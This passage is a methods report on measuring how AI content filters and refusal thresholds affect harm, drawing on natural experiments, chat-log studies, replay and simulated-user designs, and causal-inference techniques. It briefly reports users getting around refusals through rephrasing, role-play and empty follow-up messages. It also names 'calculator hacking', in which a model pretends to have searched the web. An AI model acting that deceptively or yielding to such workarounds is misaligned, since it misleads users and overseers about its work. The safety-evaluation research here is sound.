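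An analyst can still fit the curve with the smallest squared errors. If the teams are equal in size, this curve falls midway between Teams B and D, with 26.0 harms at lenient, 20.4 at medium and 8.8 at strict. Adding one more properly randomized team raises the estimate for medium from 12.0 to 20.4. If Team D had twice as many customers as each of the others, the best fit would be 24.8, 23.2 and 7.6. The estimates now depend on how the developer divides customers among teams, even though the filter works the same way throughout.

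Shen and colleagues aim to estimate the best-fitting curve. If several curves fit equally well, they take the smallest, which the Tikhonov solution approaches as its penalty shrinks to zero. A best-fitting curve always exists with a few preset settings, but with a continuous dial its existence is an extra assumption. To get valid confidence intervals, Shen and colleagues also have to estimate the part of average harm that no curve can explain, such as the gap between Teams B and D.

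Even a tiny failure of the equation can matter in a large sample. Deaner (2019), in *Nonparametric Instrumental Variables Estimation Under Misspecification*, notes that analysts regularize less as their samples grow, because sampling error shrinks. Errors from a failed assumption don't shrink, so weaker regularization magnifies them more. With normally distributed variables and a first-stage R² of 0.25, undoing the averaging doubles an error with each polynomial degree. An error of 0.1 harms per 100,000 becomes 3.2 at degree 5 and about 100 at degree 10. Deaner proves that estimators designed to recover any curve over a continuous safety setting have infinite worst-case bias, however small the failure.

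Restricting the shape of the curve limits this bias but introduces another if the true curve doesn't fit the restriction. Deaner suggests that analysts state how far the equation might fail and how sharply the curve might bend, then report the range of curves consistent with both limits. With three settings, this works even without a limit on bending. In the original example, suppose that unmodeled effects could shift each team's average by up to 0.5 harms. Harm at medium could then range from 11.5 to 24.5, but the reduction from lenient to strict would still be between 16 and 20.

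## What have better-designed studies of filters, refusals and policing found?

The cleanest evidence on filters comes from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, which twice chose at random which users would get a filter on offensive content. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) analyzed 100,000 users from each trial, half of whom had the filter. Because the choice was random, a simple comparison of the two halves estimates the filter's effect.

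In the first trial, in 2022, the filter hid a comment only after a member had reported it and a model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. By then many people had read it, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor used a Google classifier to score posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them, and hid any that scored at least 0.70 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments by about 70%.

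The trials found almost no other effects of the filter. Users with the filter visited as often as those without it, and the trials detected no difference in how much they read or wrote, or in how many offensive comments they posted. Of 24 other measures across the two trials, only one showed a significant effect. The average toxicity of the comments that people saw fell by 4.8% with the filter and by 2.6% without it, a difference that hiding toxic comments would produce directly.

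The result for offensive writing is weaker than the sample size suggests. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that they could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. But users in the second trial wrote an average of about 0.002 offensive comments on the study's scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so an effect of that size is about half the average. The trial would probably have missed a one-fifth reduction in offensive comments. The paper's Bayesian check adds little because it uses random samples of 1,000 users. For views of offensive comments in the second trial, it favored "no effect" by about ten to one, even though the full data show a 70% fall.

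The lottery also assigned the filter to readers, not writers. The filter hid offensive posts from users who had it, while the control group still saw them, whichever group the author was in. The trials therefore tested whether people write less offensively when they read less offensive content, not what happens when a writer's offensive posts are hidden from everyone.

### What happens to people whose comments disappear

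*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used 412 million Facebook comments that US adults posted in the summer of 2022, and followed the people who wrote them. Facebook scored each comment for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one threshold from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned their authors.

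As with the score cutoffs described earlier, which side of a threshold a comment falls on can serve as an instrument. The threshold did not fully determine deletion, because users could report low-scoring comments and other systems could leave high-scoring ones up. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divided the jump in later rule-breaking at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion. This is the same ratio of reduced form to first stage as before, applied to a narrow band of scores.

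They measured rule-breaking by counting how many of a person's later comments Facebook hid or deleted. For people without a recent violation, deletion reduced this number by 0.117 over the next seven days, about half the average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold. These people also wrote 4.6 fewer comments, compared with an average of 13 just below the threshold, so rule-breaking per comment fell by only about a quarter. The rest of the reduction came from people commenting less.

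Over four weeks, the drop in commenting was only 2.0 comments and no longer statistically significant, while the reduction in hidden or deleted comments had grown to 0.192. In threads with up to 20 comments, deletion prevented about 0.9 later violations, compared with an average of 1.5 just below the threshold. Leaving out the original author's comments barely changed this estimate, so deletion also affected other people. In longer threads, the estimates were too imprecise to be useful.

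Hiding had no detectable effect. For people without a recent violation, the estimate over seven days was +0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.026, which excludes a reduction more than about a tenth as large as the one from deletion. Grüning and Katsaros think the difference comes from the warning, since people whose comments are hidden don't know that anything has happened. This is plausible, but the two thresholds apply to different comments, and hiding might do more at a higher threshold.

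Comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden already, so the study estimates the effect of deleting a comment rather than hiding it. It also measures recorded harm, so it would miss threats from users who had learned to get past the classifier.

Neither the Nextdoor nor the Facebook paper reports an ordinary regression for comparison.

### How people react to refusals

A chatbot's refusal is visible to the user, so it is more like a deletion and warning than a hidden comment. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two public collections of chat logs to estimate how refusals by 15 deployed models affected whether users sent another message after the model's first reply. This outcome measures continued use, not harm, because someone who leaves after a refusal may have given up on a dangerous plan or on a harmless question.

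The study relies on the fact that chatbots generate their words partly at random. One request for a cartoon synopsis appears word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times and answered it once. Among identical prompts, which ones are refused is close to random. But most prompts in the logs have no exact duplicate, so Kireyev's main estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for a numerical summary of each prompt's text and a score of its risk.

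This estimate adjusts for logged variables but uses no instrument, so hidden confounding can still bias it. For example, the summary might omit a phrase that marks an attempt to trick the model, and that phrase could affect both the refusal and the user's decision to continue.

Kireyev obtained reasonably precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and log. Seven show statistically significant falls in the share of users who continued, ranging from 2.9 percentage points to 17.4 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The other six are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the highest of them is a rise of 8.2 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

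The table compares some of these estimates with the plain difference between refused and answered conversations, in percentage points.

| Model | Plain difference | Adjusted estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala-13b | −21 | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, risky prompts | +2 | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky prompts | +13 | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | −16 | −24.5 | −36.1 to −12.9 |

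Models refuse risky prompts more often, and people who send such prompts are less likely to continue the conversation regardless of how the model responds. For Koala, most of the unadjusted difference in continuation therefore comes from the prompts. For GPT-4o-mini, adjusting for the prompts reverses the sign of the difference, although the interval still includes zero.

Llama-2 is not among the 13. It refused 68% of risky prompts, and its refusals were so predictable that few prompts similar to the refused ones got an answer. Kireyev attributes its large adjusted estimate to extrapolation. Llama-2's data therefore provided some of the weakest evidence about the effect of safeguards, even though its safeguards were the strictest. Analysts have the same problem when a developer gives every customer of a certain type the same setting.

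Kireyev also calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the results. In six of the 13 cases, it would have to more than triple the odds of refusal between matched prompts before the difference stopped being statistically significant. That count makes the results look more robust than they are, because two of the six, Koala and GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, have main estimates that are not significant. They meet this threshold with a matching method that uses only the risk score and ignores what the prompt asks for.

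The results for GPT-4 are more robust. When Kireyev used a different classifier to identify refusals, the estimates for three successive versions changed from −17.4, −13.4 and −9.8 to −13.8, −11.8 and −6.8. Some of the smaller effects for other models were no longer statistically significant.

A further message also doesn't mean that the user is satisfied. Across the 13 cases, 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% used tricks such as role-play to get around the refusal. Only 6.5% of messages after an answer used such tricks. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo log, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model reply again, and in a spot check the new reply often contained what the model had just refused to write. To find out whether refusals prevent harm, a developer would have to follow the user through these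 later attempts.

Kireyev argues that developers can rarely measure such effects by experiment. They would have to answer some risky requests that they normally refuse, which is an ethical problem. Companies that build products on another firm's model can't adjust its refusals, and switching models would also change the quality, style, speed and cost of the answers. And nobody can run an experiment on past conversations. Kireyev still prefers experiments where they are possible. The ethical objection is weaker for borderline requests, many of which are harmless, and for tests that only make a filter stricter.

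### Police and crime

Economists have worked on a similar problem in policing for much longer. Cities with a lot of crime hire a lot of police, so naive analyses "tend to find that police cause crime", as *The Effect of Police on Crime* (Marginal Revolution, 2003) put it.

*Using Electoral Cycles in Police Hiring to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (Levitt, 1997) used elections as an instrument. Police forces grow faster in mayoral and gubernatorial election years, and the electoral calendar doesn't depend on crime. Using data on 59 large US cities from 1970 to 1992, Levitt concluded that police substantially reduce violent crime and have a smaller effect on property crime. A 1995 working paper of the same title had estimated that each additional officer prevents eight to ten serious crimes.

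Justin McCrary then found a mistake in Levitt's computer program and explained it in a 2002 comment, which accompanies McCrary (2019), *Are Big Cities More Dangerous?*. Levitt analyzed seven types of crime together and meant to give less weight to those that fluctuate most from year to year, but the program gave them more. Murder fluctuates most, so it dominated the result for violent crime and made that result look precise. The table shows the percentage change in crime for 1% more police, with standard errors in parentheses.

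| | Violent crime | Property crime |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, published | −0.27 (0.06) | −0.23 (0.09) |
| Instrument, published | −1.39 (0.55) | −0.38 (0.83) |
| Regression, corrected | −0.12 (0.06) | −0.13 (0.04) |
| Instrument, corrected | −0.79 (0.61) | 0.00 (0.34) |

The corrected estimate for violent crime is compatible with no effect, with the regression's small effect and with a very large one, so it can't show that the regression was biased. In these data, the regression's estimate had the right sign. The corrected estimate was imprecise because the instrument was weak, with elections explaining only about 2% of the variation in police growth. McCrary collected new data on mayoral elections that predicted hiring slightly better, but the estimates became no more precise.

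Levitt conceded the errors in a reply and tried other instruments, the numbers of firefighters and other municipal workers. *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (Klick and Tabarrok, 2005) reports that, with these instruments, he found a statistically significant reduction in crime from more police. A city probably hires more firefighters and more police when its budget grows, so the new instruments are valid only if bigger budgets don't reduce crime in other ways, such as through better street lighting.

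Klick and Tabarrok used terror alerts in Washington, DC, to estimate the effect of police on crime. The federal alert level rose from "elevated" to "high" four times between March 2002 and July 2003, and each time the city's police put more officers on the street for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime. On high-alert days the city had about seven fewer crimes, a fall of 6.6%. In the district around the National Mall, where the extra officers were probably concentrated, crime fell by about 15%.

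The study measured this reduced form but not the first stage, because the police would not confirm how many extra officers they deployed. Klick and Tabarrok heard unofficially that the department switched from three 8-hour shifts to two 12-hour shifts, which would put 50% more officers on the street at any time. Dividing −15% by 50% gives −0.3, so 1% more police reduces crime by 0.3%. If the true increase was 25%, the effect per officer was twice as large.

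An alert might also reduce crime by keeping tourists away, which would violate exclusion. To check, Klick and Tabarrok looked at midday subway ridership, which fell by less than 3% on high-alert days. Controlling for it reduced the estimated drop in crime only from 7.3 to 6.0 crimes a day. Burglary, which rarely involves tourists, also fell. Crime didn't rise in other districts, so they found no sign that criminals had moved there.

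The reduction came mainly from car theft and theft from cars, and violent crime near the Mall did not change. Klick and Tabarrok put the fall in car crime there at 43%, but they appear to have divided the drop by the average for high-alert days. Compared with ordinary days, the fall is about 30%. There were only four alerts, so an unrelated event during one of them could have affected the results.

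Errors in police counts, more than confounding, may explain why older regressions found so little effect. *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2018) compared two official counts of police officers in the same cities. One count shows New York losing almost a quarter of its force in 2003 and hiring most of it back the next year, but the police department's own records show no such drop. The two counts agree closely on the size of each force but poorly on yearly changes. When one count grows by an extra 1%, the other grows on average by only 0.22%.

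If these errors are random, a regression on yearly changes recovers only about 22% of the true effect. Chalfin and McCrary corrected for this and got effects four to five times as large as those in earlier regressions. For murder, the estimate was −0.67, give or take 0.47. They did not use an instrument that shifts police numbers. Adding controls such as city budgets changed little, which they took as a hint that confounding matters less than economists had thought. An analyst who finds only a weak relation between a filter's strictness and harm should therefore check that the log records the settings correctly before blaming confounding.

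### Straight lines and flexible curves

The policing studies summarize an effect in one number. Horowitz gives examples in which estimating a whole curve leads to a different conclusion than assuming a straight line, even with the same data and instrument. These examples don't compare using an instrument with running an ordinary regression.

One example is a study of 2,049 fourth-grade classes in Israel. The instrument is the class size that a school would have if it divided its pupils equally into as few classes as possible, with no more than 40 in each. A school with 40 pupils would have one class, and a school with 41 would have two classes of about 20. Assuming a linear effect, each additional pupil is estimated to lower the average reading score by 0.110 points (standard error 0.040). This looks like clear evidence that large classes are harmful.

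If the relationship isn't assumed to be a straight line, the confidence band is wide enough to contain both rising and falling curves. Horowitz could reject the straight line, but not the hypothesis that class size makes no difference. For classes with few disadvantaged pupils, the flexible curve had an average slope of +0.064, with a standard error of 0.14. The resulting confidence interval includes the original estimate of −0.110, so the flexible estimate doesn't refute the original finding. It does show that the original estimate's apparent precision came from assuming a straight line.

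The flexible curve was informative in another example. Horowitz used data on 1,655 British households to estimate how the share of spending that goes on food changes with total spending (an Engel curve), with household earnings as the instrument. From these data, Horowitz could reject both a quadratic and a cubic curve, either of which an analyst might have chosen by default.

The last example estimates the effect of schooling on earnings, using whether there was a four-year college nearby as the instrument. This instrument has only two values, so it can't determine a curve over many possible years of schooling. Horowitz assumed that more schooling never reduces earnings and that people who choose more schooling earn at least as much on average as those who choose less. Under these assumptions, the upper limit on the return to four years of college is between 38% and 52%, depending on work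 experience. Estimates from straight-line models had ranged from 36% to 78%.

### Applying these designs to refusal thresholds

Nobody appears to have published an NPIV estimate for a refusal threshold. The Facebook comparison is probably the easiest of the designs above for an AI developer to copy, because it needs only the classifier's scores, the threshold and a record of what each user did next. Its estimate would apply only to requests that score close to the threshold, but those are the requests a small change in the threshold would affect.

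The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over to chatbots. A Facebook user writes for an audience, and deleting a comment can stop other people from joining in. A chatbot user is usually alone and can try again within seconds, as many did in Kireyev's data. The Nextdoor results also suggest measuring how much harmful content a filter stops separately from whether users change what they try to do, because a filter can do the first without the second.

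The elections example suggests how much data a weak instrument would require. If an instrument explained 2% of the variation in a filter's strictness, a developer would need about 22 million independent conversations to estimate a straight-line effect with a standard error of 3 per 100,000, according to the earlier formula for rare harm. By Newey's calculation, the estimated quadratic term would then have about 50 times the variance of the linear one, so the developer would have little chance of finding where the curve flattens.

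## When is an experiment, a replay or a bound the better choice?

A developer with no instrument, or only a weak one, can still learn something about its threshold by replaying old requests, running its own lottery to create an instrument, or calculating how much hidden risk could have biased the estimate from its log.

| Method | What it identifies | Main cost | Who faces extra risk during the study |
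|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored requests | What each threshold would block, and what the model would write | Computing power and access to stored conversations | Nobody |
| Simulated users | How a language model expects people to react | Computing power | Nobody |
| Lottery over settings | Average harm at each setting in the lottery | Millions of conversations | People harmed through customers with looser settings |
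| Small random offsets | The slope of harm near present settings | Often tens of millions of conversations | People harmed through the slightly looser half |
| Proxy-variable methods | The response function, if the proxies are valid | Two suitable measurements of each customer's danger | Nobody |
| Sensitivity analysis and bounds | A range for the effect | Judgments about hidden risk | Nobody |

### Replaying stored requests

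The Jev test was a replay because every threshold processed the same requests. A developer can do the same with live traffic by running a new filter in shadow mode, where it scores requests but blocks nothing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a new filter run this way flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. The 0.05% figure measures how much traffic the new filter would block, but not how much harm that would prevent.

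OpenAI has used replay to forecast how a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers compared the results with the rates of misbehavior after release. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

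When a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, replay was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming nothing would change. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, which engineers can fix.

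Replay also misses very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of 1 million. OpenAI therefore considers targeted tests better for rare but severe risks.

### Simulated users

Replay can't show how people would react to a different filter, because the stored messages are reactions to the old one. A developer might simulate the new reactions with a language model that plays the user. The bank Nubank uses similar simulations to screen new versions of its customer-service agents. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a batch of 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes, and the simulations have caught failed tool calls before any customer saw them. Nubank still bases deployment decisions on live outcomes.

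Simulated users are less reliable for estimating a causal effect. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a simulated user starts as a short description, such as "a 30-year-old man", and the language model infers the rest from the conversation. If a health coach uses technical language, the model may play a serious athlete. If the coach speaks in general terms, the model may play someone less active, so the two versions of the coach would be compared on different people.

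The same could happen with refusals. Suppose the model plays a determined attacker in 10% of conversations where the user gets an answer, but in 30% where the user gets a refusal. Determined attackers go on to try a trick 80% of the time and other users 10%, whatever reply they got. Tricks then follow 17% of answers and 31% of refusals. The simulation shows an effect of 14 percentage points, although no user behaves differently because of a refusal. In the notation of Lin and colleagues,

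true effect = observed difference − selection bias

and here the selection bias is the whole 14 points.

To detect this drift, they asked simulated users control questions about things the treatment could not change, such as race or citizenship. In one experiment, users read a leading statement before answering a survey question. In another, a recommender praised or disparaged a book or a film. The answers to the control questions differed between the two versions of each treatment for most of the models tested, which included Gemini 3 Flash and several open models. Some of the measured difference is noise, because with 30 trials per version, a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers would show a gap of about 10 points by chance.

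Adding the same extra details to the user's description in both versions often reduced the drift. General details such as income and education made it worse at first for several models, while answers to questions about the experiment's topic helped more. GPT-OSS-20B showed little improvement in the recommender tests. Lin and colleagues suggest that capable models may drift more because they are better at inferring who would be having a given conversation. For a filter, the most important details to hold constant would be the user's intentions and skill, which developers know little about.

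### Combining replay with a small experiment

Jin and Syrgkanis use replay only to find out what a model would write, and real people to find out how good the result is. Their design has three sources of data:

- a large log in which users chose their own model,
- a small experiment that assigned models at random, and
- a simulator that reruns any of the models on stored contexts.

A context c is everything the model receives, and m is its output. Let r(c,m) be the average score that output m gets in context c in the experiment. The theorem of Jin and Syrgkanis is that, for any model in the experiment,

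value of the model = average of r(c,m) over contexts and replayed outputs

The theorem has five assumptions, and it also requires that the choice of model affects the score only through the output.

1. The experiment assigns models at random.
2. The simulator produces the same mix of outputs as the deployed model, and the experiment has scored outputs of every kind it produces.
3. The same output, in the same context and for the same kind of user, gets the same scores on average in the log, the experiment and the deployed service.
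4. Once we know the context and the model, the user's hidden traits have no further influence on the output.
5. The contexts in the experiment are typical of the population that the developer cares about.

The first and fourth assumptions together imply that different outputs in the same context reach the same mix of users, so self-selection does not affect r. The second ensures that the mix of outputs is right, the third lets the analyst apply r to the deployed service, and the fifth justifies averaging over contexts.

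The log doesn't appear in the theorem. A random experiment alone would also identify each model's average value, but with replay, a score for one model's output can help evaluate another model that writes something similar.

The same reasoning could apply to a filter, where the output is either a reply or a refusal. Suppose an experiment compares thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, and finds that replies to requests scoring between 0.5 and 0.6 lead to harm 1% of the time. If a replay shows that 2,000 of every 100,000 requests score in that range, a threshold of 0.6 would allow 20 more harms per 100,000 requests than a threshold of 0.5. The developer can work this out without trying 0.6, but can't do the same for 0.9. Both thresholds in the experiment block a request that scores 0.8, so the harm from replying to it was never measured.

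Jin and Syrgkanis tested six methods of using the log. In one test, 20 systems summarized 48 news articles, and each method recommended a system for each article. The table shows how far the recommended summary fell short of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the log had 2,000 entries.

| Scored outputs in the experiment | Experiment only | Log only | Log and experiment pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
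| 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |

The biased log was more useful than an experiment with only 20 scores, but with 200 scores the analyst did slightly better by ignoring the log. The pattern was the same with a log ten times as large.

In a second test, on software repairs, methods that used outcomes from the log did best when the score mostly reflected whether a repair worked, but using the log only to learn a compact description of each repair was better when the score mostly reflected qualities such as the repair's size. In both tests, the researchers created the log and the experiment by resampling stored outputs, so neither included real users' choices. They recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomized trial.

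The fourth assumption restricts the method to a single round of conversation, so it doesn't cover attackers who keep trying. An attacker who gets a refusal rewrites the request, and the final output depends on the attacker's skill and patience as well as on the first prompt. Suppose a lenient filter lets through half of an attacker's requests and a strict one lets through a tenth. A replay of first requests shows an 80% reduction. If every attacker tries five times and each attempt is independent, 97% get past the lenient filter at least once and 41% get past the strict one, a reduction of only 58%. To measure the reduction across repeated attempts, the developer has to randomize settings by user or customer and count all the harm that follows, including from later attempts.

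### Small random offsets

A developer can create an instrument without giving up its risk-based policy. It keeps each customer's usual setting and adds a small random offset:

new setting = usual setting + ζε

Here a coin toss sets ε to +1 or −1, and ζ is the size of the offset. The chemistry forum's filter is still stricter than the insurer's, but each is slightly stricter or looser than it would have been. Wager and Xu (*Experimenting in Equilibrium*, 2019) proposed this design for payments on platforms such as ride-sharing services. A regression of harm on the offset estimates the slope of g near the usual settings. The coin toss is unrelated to hidden danger, and exclusion holds if the developer changes nothing else at the same time.

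Small offsets need a lot of data. For the same rare harm as before, reaching a standard error of SE takes 0.0004/(ζ² × SE²) conversations. For a standard error of 3 per 100,000, that is 1.8 million conversations with an offset of half a standard deviation (ζ = 0.5) and 44 million with a tenth (ζ = 0.1). Both figures assume a separate coin toss for each conversation. Assigning offsets by customer would require more conversations.

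The slope describes only settings close to those in use. If no customer is near x = 2, the offsets don't show how much harm would occur there. *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference* (2020) describes an experiment among farmers that avoids this problem by running in waves, varying the share of people treated first around 50% and then around 70%. A developer already has customers at different usual settings, but those at the strict end are there because they are dangerous. If the filter works differently for them, their slope will not apply to the insurer. To learn the whole curve for everyone, the developer would have to randomize the usual settings too.

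Offsets also can't show what happens when everybody's setting changes at once. Wager and Xu give the example of a platform that pays its drivers more. If only a few get the raise, they will work more, but if all of them do, they compete for the same passengers. A similar problem arises with filters when blocked attackers move to customers with looser settings. Wager and Xu correct for this with a model in which drivers affect one another only through the total supply. Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, extend the approach to thresholds that people try to beat, such as a college's admission cutoff. Their model assumes the college has a fixed number of places, but a filter doesn't block a fixed number of requests, so a developer would need its own model of where attackers go.

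### Is it ethical to randomize a safeguard?

*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) argues for small price offsets because large ones would worsen customer experience too much. With safeguards, small offsets can do more total harm than large ones because they require more conversations. If the true slope is −6, an offset of 0.1 adds 0.6 harms per 100,000 conversations in the looser half, which makes about 130 extra harms over the 44 million conversations required. An offset of 0.5 adds 3 per 100,000 but needs far fewer conversations, so it causes only about 27.

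If g is a straight line, the harms avoided in the stricter half offset those added in the looser half, so the total stays the same. But the experiment changes who is harmed, and those people may be third parties who never agreed to take part. If g flattens as settings get stricter, loosening adds more harm than tightening removes, and the total rises.

For mild harms, such as insults, a short lottery seems acceptable if the developer monitors it and stops it if harm rises unexpectedly. The developer can also avoid loosening anyone's filter by tightening the setting a full step for a randomly chosen half of customers. This is as precise as an offset of plus or minus half a step. The main drawback is that the filter refuses more harmless requests, which matters when people are asking about symptoms or medicines.

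Without a lottery, developers often change the filter for everybody at once, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier in August. That exposes more people to any mistake and provides no comparison group. If a developer has already decided to loosen a filter in stages, choosing the order by lottery adds no risk overall.

To have an 80% chance of detecting that a safeguard halves the rate of some catastrophe, a developer would have to continue the experiment until about 70 catastrophes had occurred, whatever the rate. Roughly 47 of them would be in the group without the safeguard. No developer should run such a test, and Kireyev's objection to answering risky requests for the sake of an experiment is strongest here. Williams and colleagues make a related point about AI agents, which could leak information or damage live systems during a test meant to forecast such accidents.

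For these harms, a developer has to rely on replay and on attacks staged in a closed environment. These tests can show whether a safeguard stops known techniques, but not how much harm it prevents in the world. A lottery that only tightens the filter could still measure how many more harmless requests the tighter filter refuses.

### Sensitivity analysis

An analyst who has only the log can ask how strong hidden risk would have to be to overturn the regression. One common answer is the robustness value, which Cinelli and Hazlett introduced in 2020. It is the share of the unexplained variation in both strictness and harm that a hidden factor would have to account for to bring the estimate to zero:

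robustness value = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

In the worked example, f is the slope, 1.2, times the ratio of the scatter in strictness to the remaining scatter in harm, 1/12, which gives 0.1. The robustness value is then 9.5%. Hidden danger accounts for 36% of the variation in strictness and 64% of the remaining variation in harm, so it easily reverses the sign. The analyst can't see those percentages, but may well suspect that account managers know enough for hidden danger to exceed 9.5%.

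The sensitivity calculation needs a correction when a developer sets strictness by customer and the analyst uses one row per conversation. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, notes that a confounder at the customer level can't explain differences between one customer's conversations. The ordinary formula allows for the possibility that it can, which makes the result look too fragile. Strezhnev corrects this by dividing f² by the share of the unexplained variation that lies between groups (here, customers). In a study of rising sea levels and attitudes to climate policy, the correction raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%.

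The difference is much larger for rare harm. If the slope is again +1.2 and customers' underlying harm rates have a standard deviation of 40 per 100,000, the robustness value is about 0.06% when computed by conversation and 3% when computed by customer.

Knowing the direction of the bias helps too. If strictness rises with hidden risk overall, the bias is positive and the true slope must be below the regression's +1.2. This doesn't prove that the filter works, since the true slope could still be zero. If the analyst also accepts the earlier limit of 9 on the size of the bias, the true slope lies between −7.8 and +1.2, rather than −7.8 and +10.2. If the regression slope had been −2, knowing the direction alone would have shown that the filter prevents at least 2 harms per step.

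The direction of the bias has to come from knowledge of how people choose settings, and it may be unclear when careful customers also choose strict filters. Sensitivity analysis usually deals with one problem at a time. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists handling several kinds of bias at once as an open problem, and a filter log may have both confounding and detection that varies by setting.

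### Bounds

Bounds avoid most judgments about hidden risk by giving the full range of effects that the data allow. For a yes-or-no outcome, *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) explains that this range always includes zero without further assumptions. The range is particularly wide for rare harm. Suppose half of all conversations have a strict filter and 41 harms per 100,000, while the other half have a lenient filter and 40 harms per 100,000. Nobody knows what would have happened to each half under the other setting, so the effect could be anywhere from about −50,000 to +50,000 per 100,000.

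Assumptions narrow the range. *Partial Identification of Treatment Effects for Generalizability* (2016) uses the assumption that a treatment can push the outcome in only one direction, which puts one end of the range at zero. If the analyst also knows that harm under the lenient filter would never exceed 100 per 100,000 in either half, the effect must be between about −50 and 0. An auditor can use this range to judge the most harm a filter could prevent, but not to test whether the filter backfires, because the assumption already rules that out.

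*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) gives bounds for cases between no confounding and unlimited confounding. It assumes that hidden causes affect the choice of treatment for some share of units, and proves that the range of possible effects never shrinks as that share grows. An analyst can therefore raise the share from zero until the range first includes zero. When harm is rare, a small share is enough. Suppose a log shows 20 harms per 100,000 conversations under the strict filter and 40 under the lenient one, with half of conversations on each. Ten confounded conversations in every 100,000 would be enough to explain the whole difference.

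### Proxies for hidden risk

Proximal methods can recover the response function without an instrument if the analyst has two imperfect measurements of hidden danger. The first, w, must be something the filter's setting can't affect, such as complaints about the customer's website from before the customer started using the assistant. The second, p, may influence the setting but must not affect harm in any other way. A risk questionnaire from sign-up might qualify. The errors in the two measurements must also be unrelated.

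*Instrumental and Proximal Causal Inference with Gaussian Processes* sets out the two steps. The analyst first finds a "bridge" function h that solves

E[y|x,p] = ∫ h(x,w) f(w|x,p) dw

and then averages it over all customers:

g(x) = ∫ h(x,w) f(w) dw

The first step has the same form as Newey and Powell's equation. *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* (2026) notes that h is not the response curve, so the second step is necessary.

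In the linear example, suppose each measurement equals u plus its own unrelated error, which is as large as u. Controlling for one measurement gives a slope of −1.6, and controlling for both gives −2.8. The proximal method instead predicts w from x and p, then regresses harm on x and the predicted w, which gives h(x,w) = 40 − 6x + 12w. Because w averages zero, this yields the correct g(x) = 40 − 6x. The prediction removes the error in w because p contains no information about that error.

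If the two measurements share half of their error variance, the estimate is only −2.8. Two risk scores from the same classifier would probably have this problem. The method also fails if neither measurement reflects what the account manager knew. When the hidden risk is categorical, *Proximal Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Studies* (2021) explains that each measurement needs at least as many categories as the risk.

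The equation for h is often ill-posed, and *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020) notes that solving it takes regularization in practice. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) says h is also hard to estimate when the proxies have many dimensions, as the text of a customer's emails would. Jung avoids solving the equation by learning a compact summary of the proxies that makes the treatment groups comparable, and adjusting for that summary.

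### Choosing a method

An analyst can work down this list and stop at the first condition that applies.

1. **The question is only what a threshold would block or what a model would write.** Use replay, and add targeted tests for rare failures.
2. **The harm could be catastrophic.** Don't loosen the safeguard for an experiment. Use replay and staged attacks, and report a range for the real-world effect if the log supports one.
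3. **The developer can randomize settings, and any extra harm would be mild.** Run a lottery by customer, preferably as part of a change that is going to happen anyway. If scoring outcomes is expensive and users rarely try again, combine a smaller lottery with replay.
4. **The developer can make only small changes to each setting.** Use random offsets if there is enough traffic, and apply the result only to small changes.
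5. **Randomization is impossible, but something in past operations shifted settings for reasons unrelated to risk.** Use it as an instrument. Estimate a single slope or the effect of a planned change if it is too weak to reveal a curve.
6. **There is no instrument, but the log has two separate measurements of the hidden risk.** Use a proximal method.
7. **Only the confounded log is available.** Report the regression with a sensitivity analysis, and use the direction of the bias as a limit if there is good evidence for it. If the range still includes both benefit and harm, tell the developer that the log can't settle the question.
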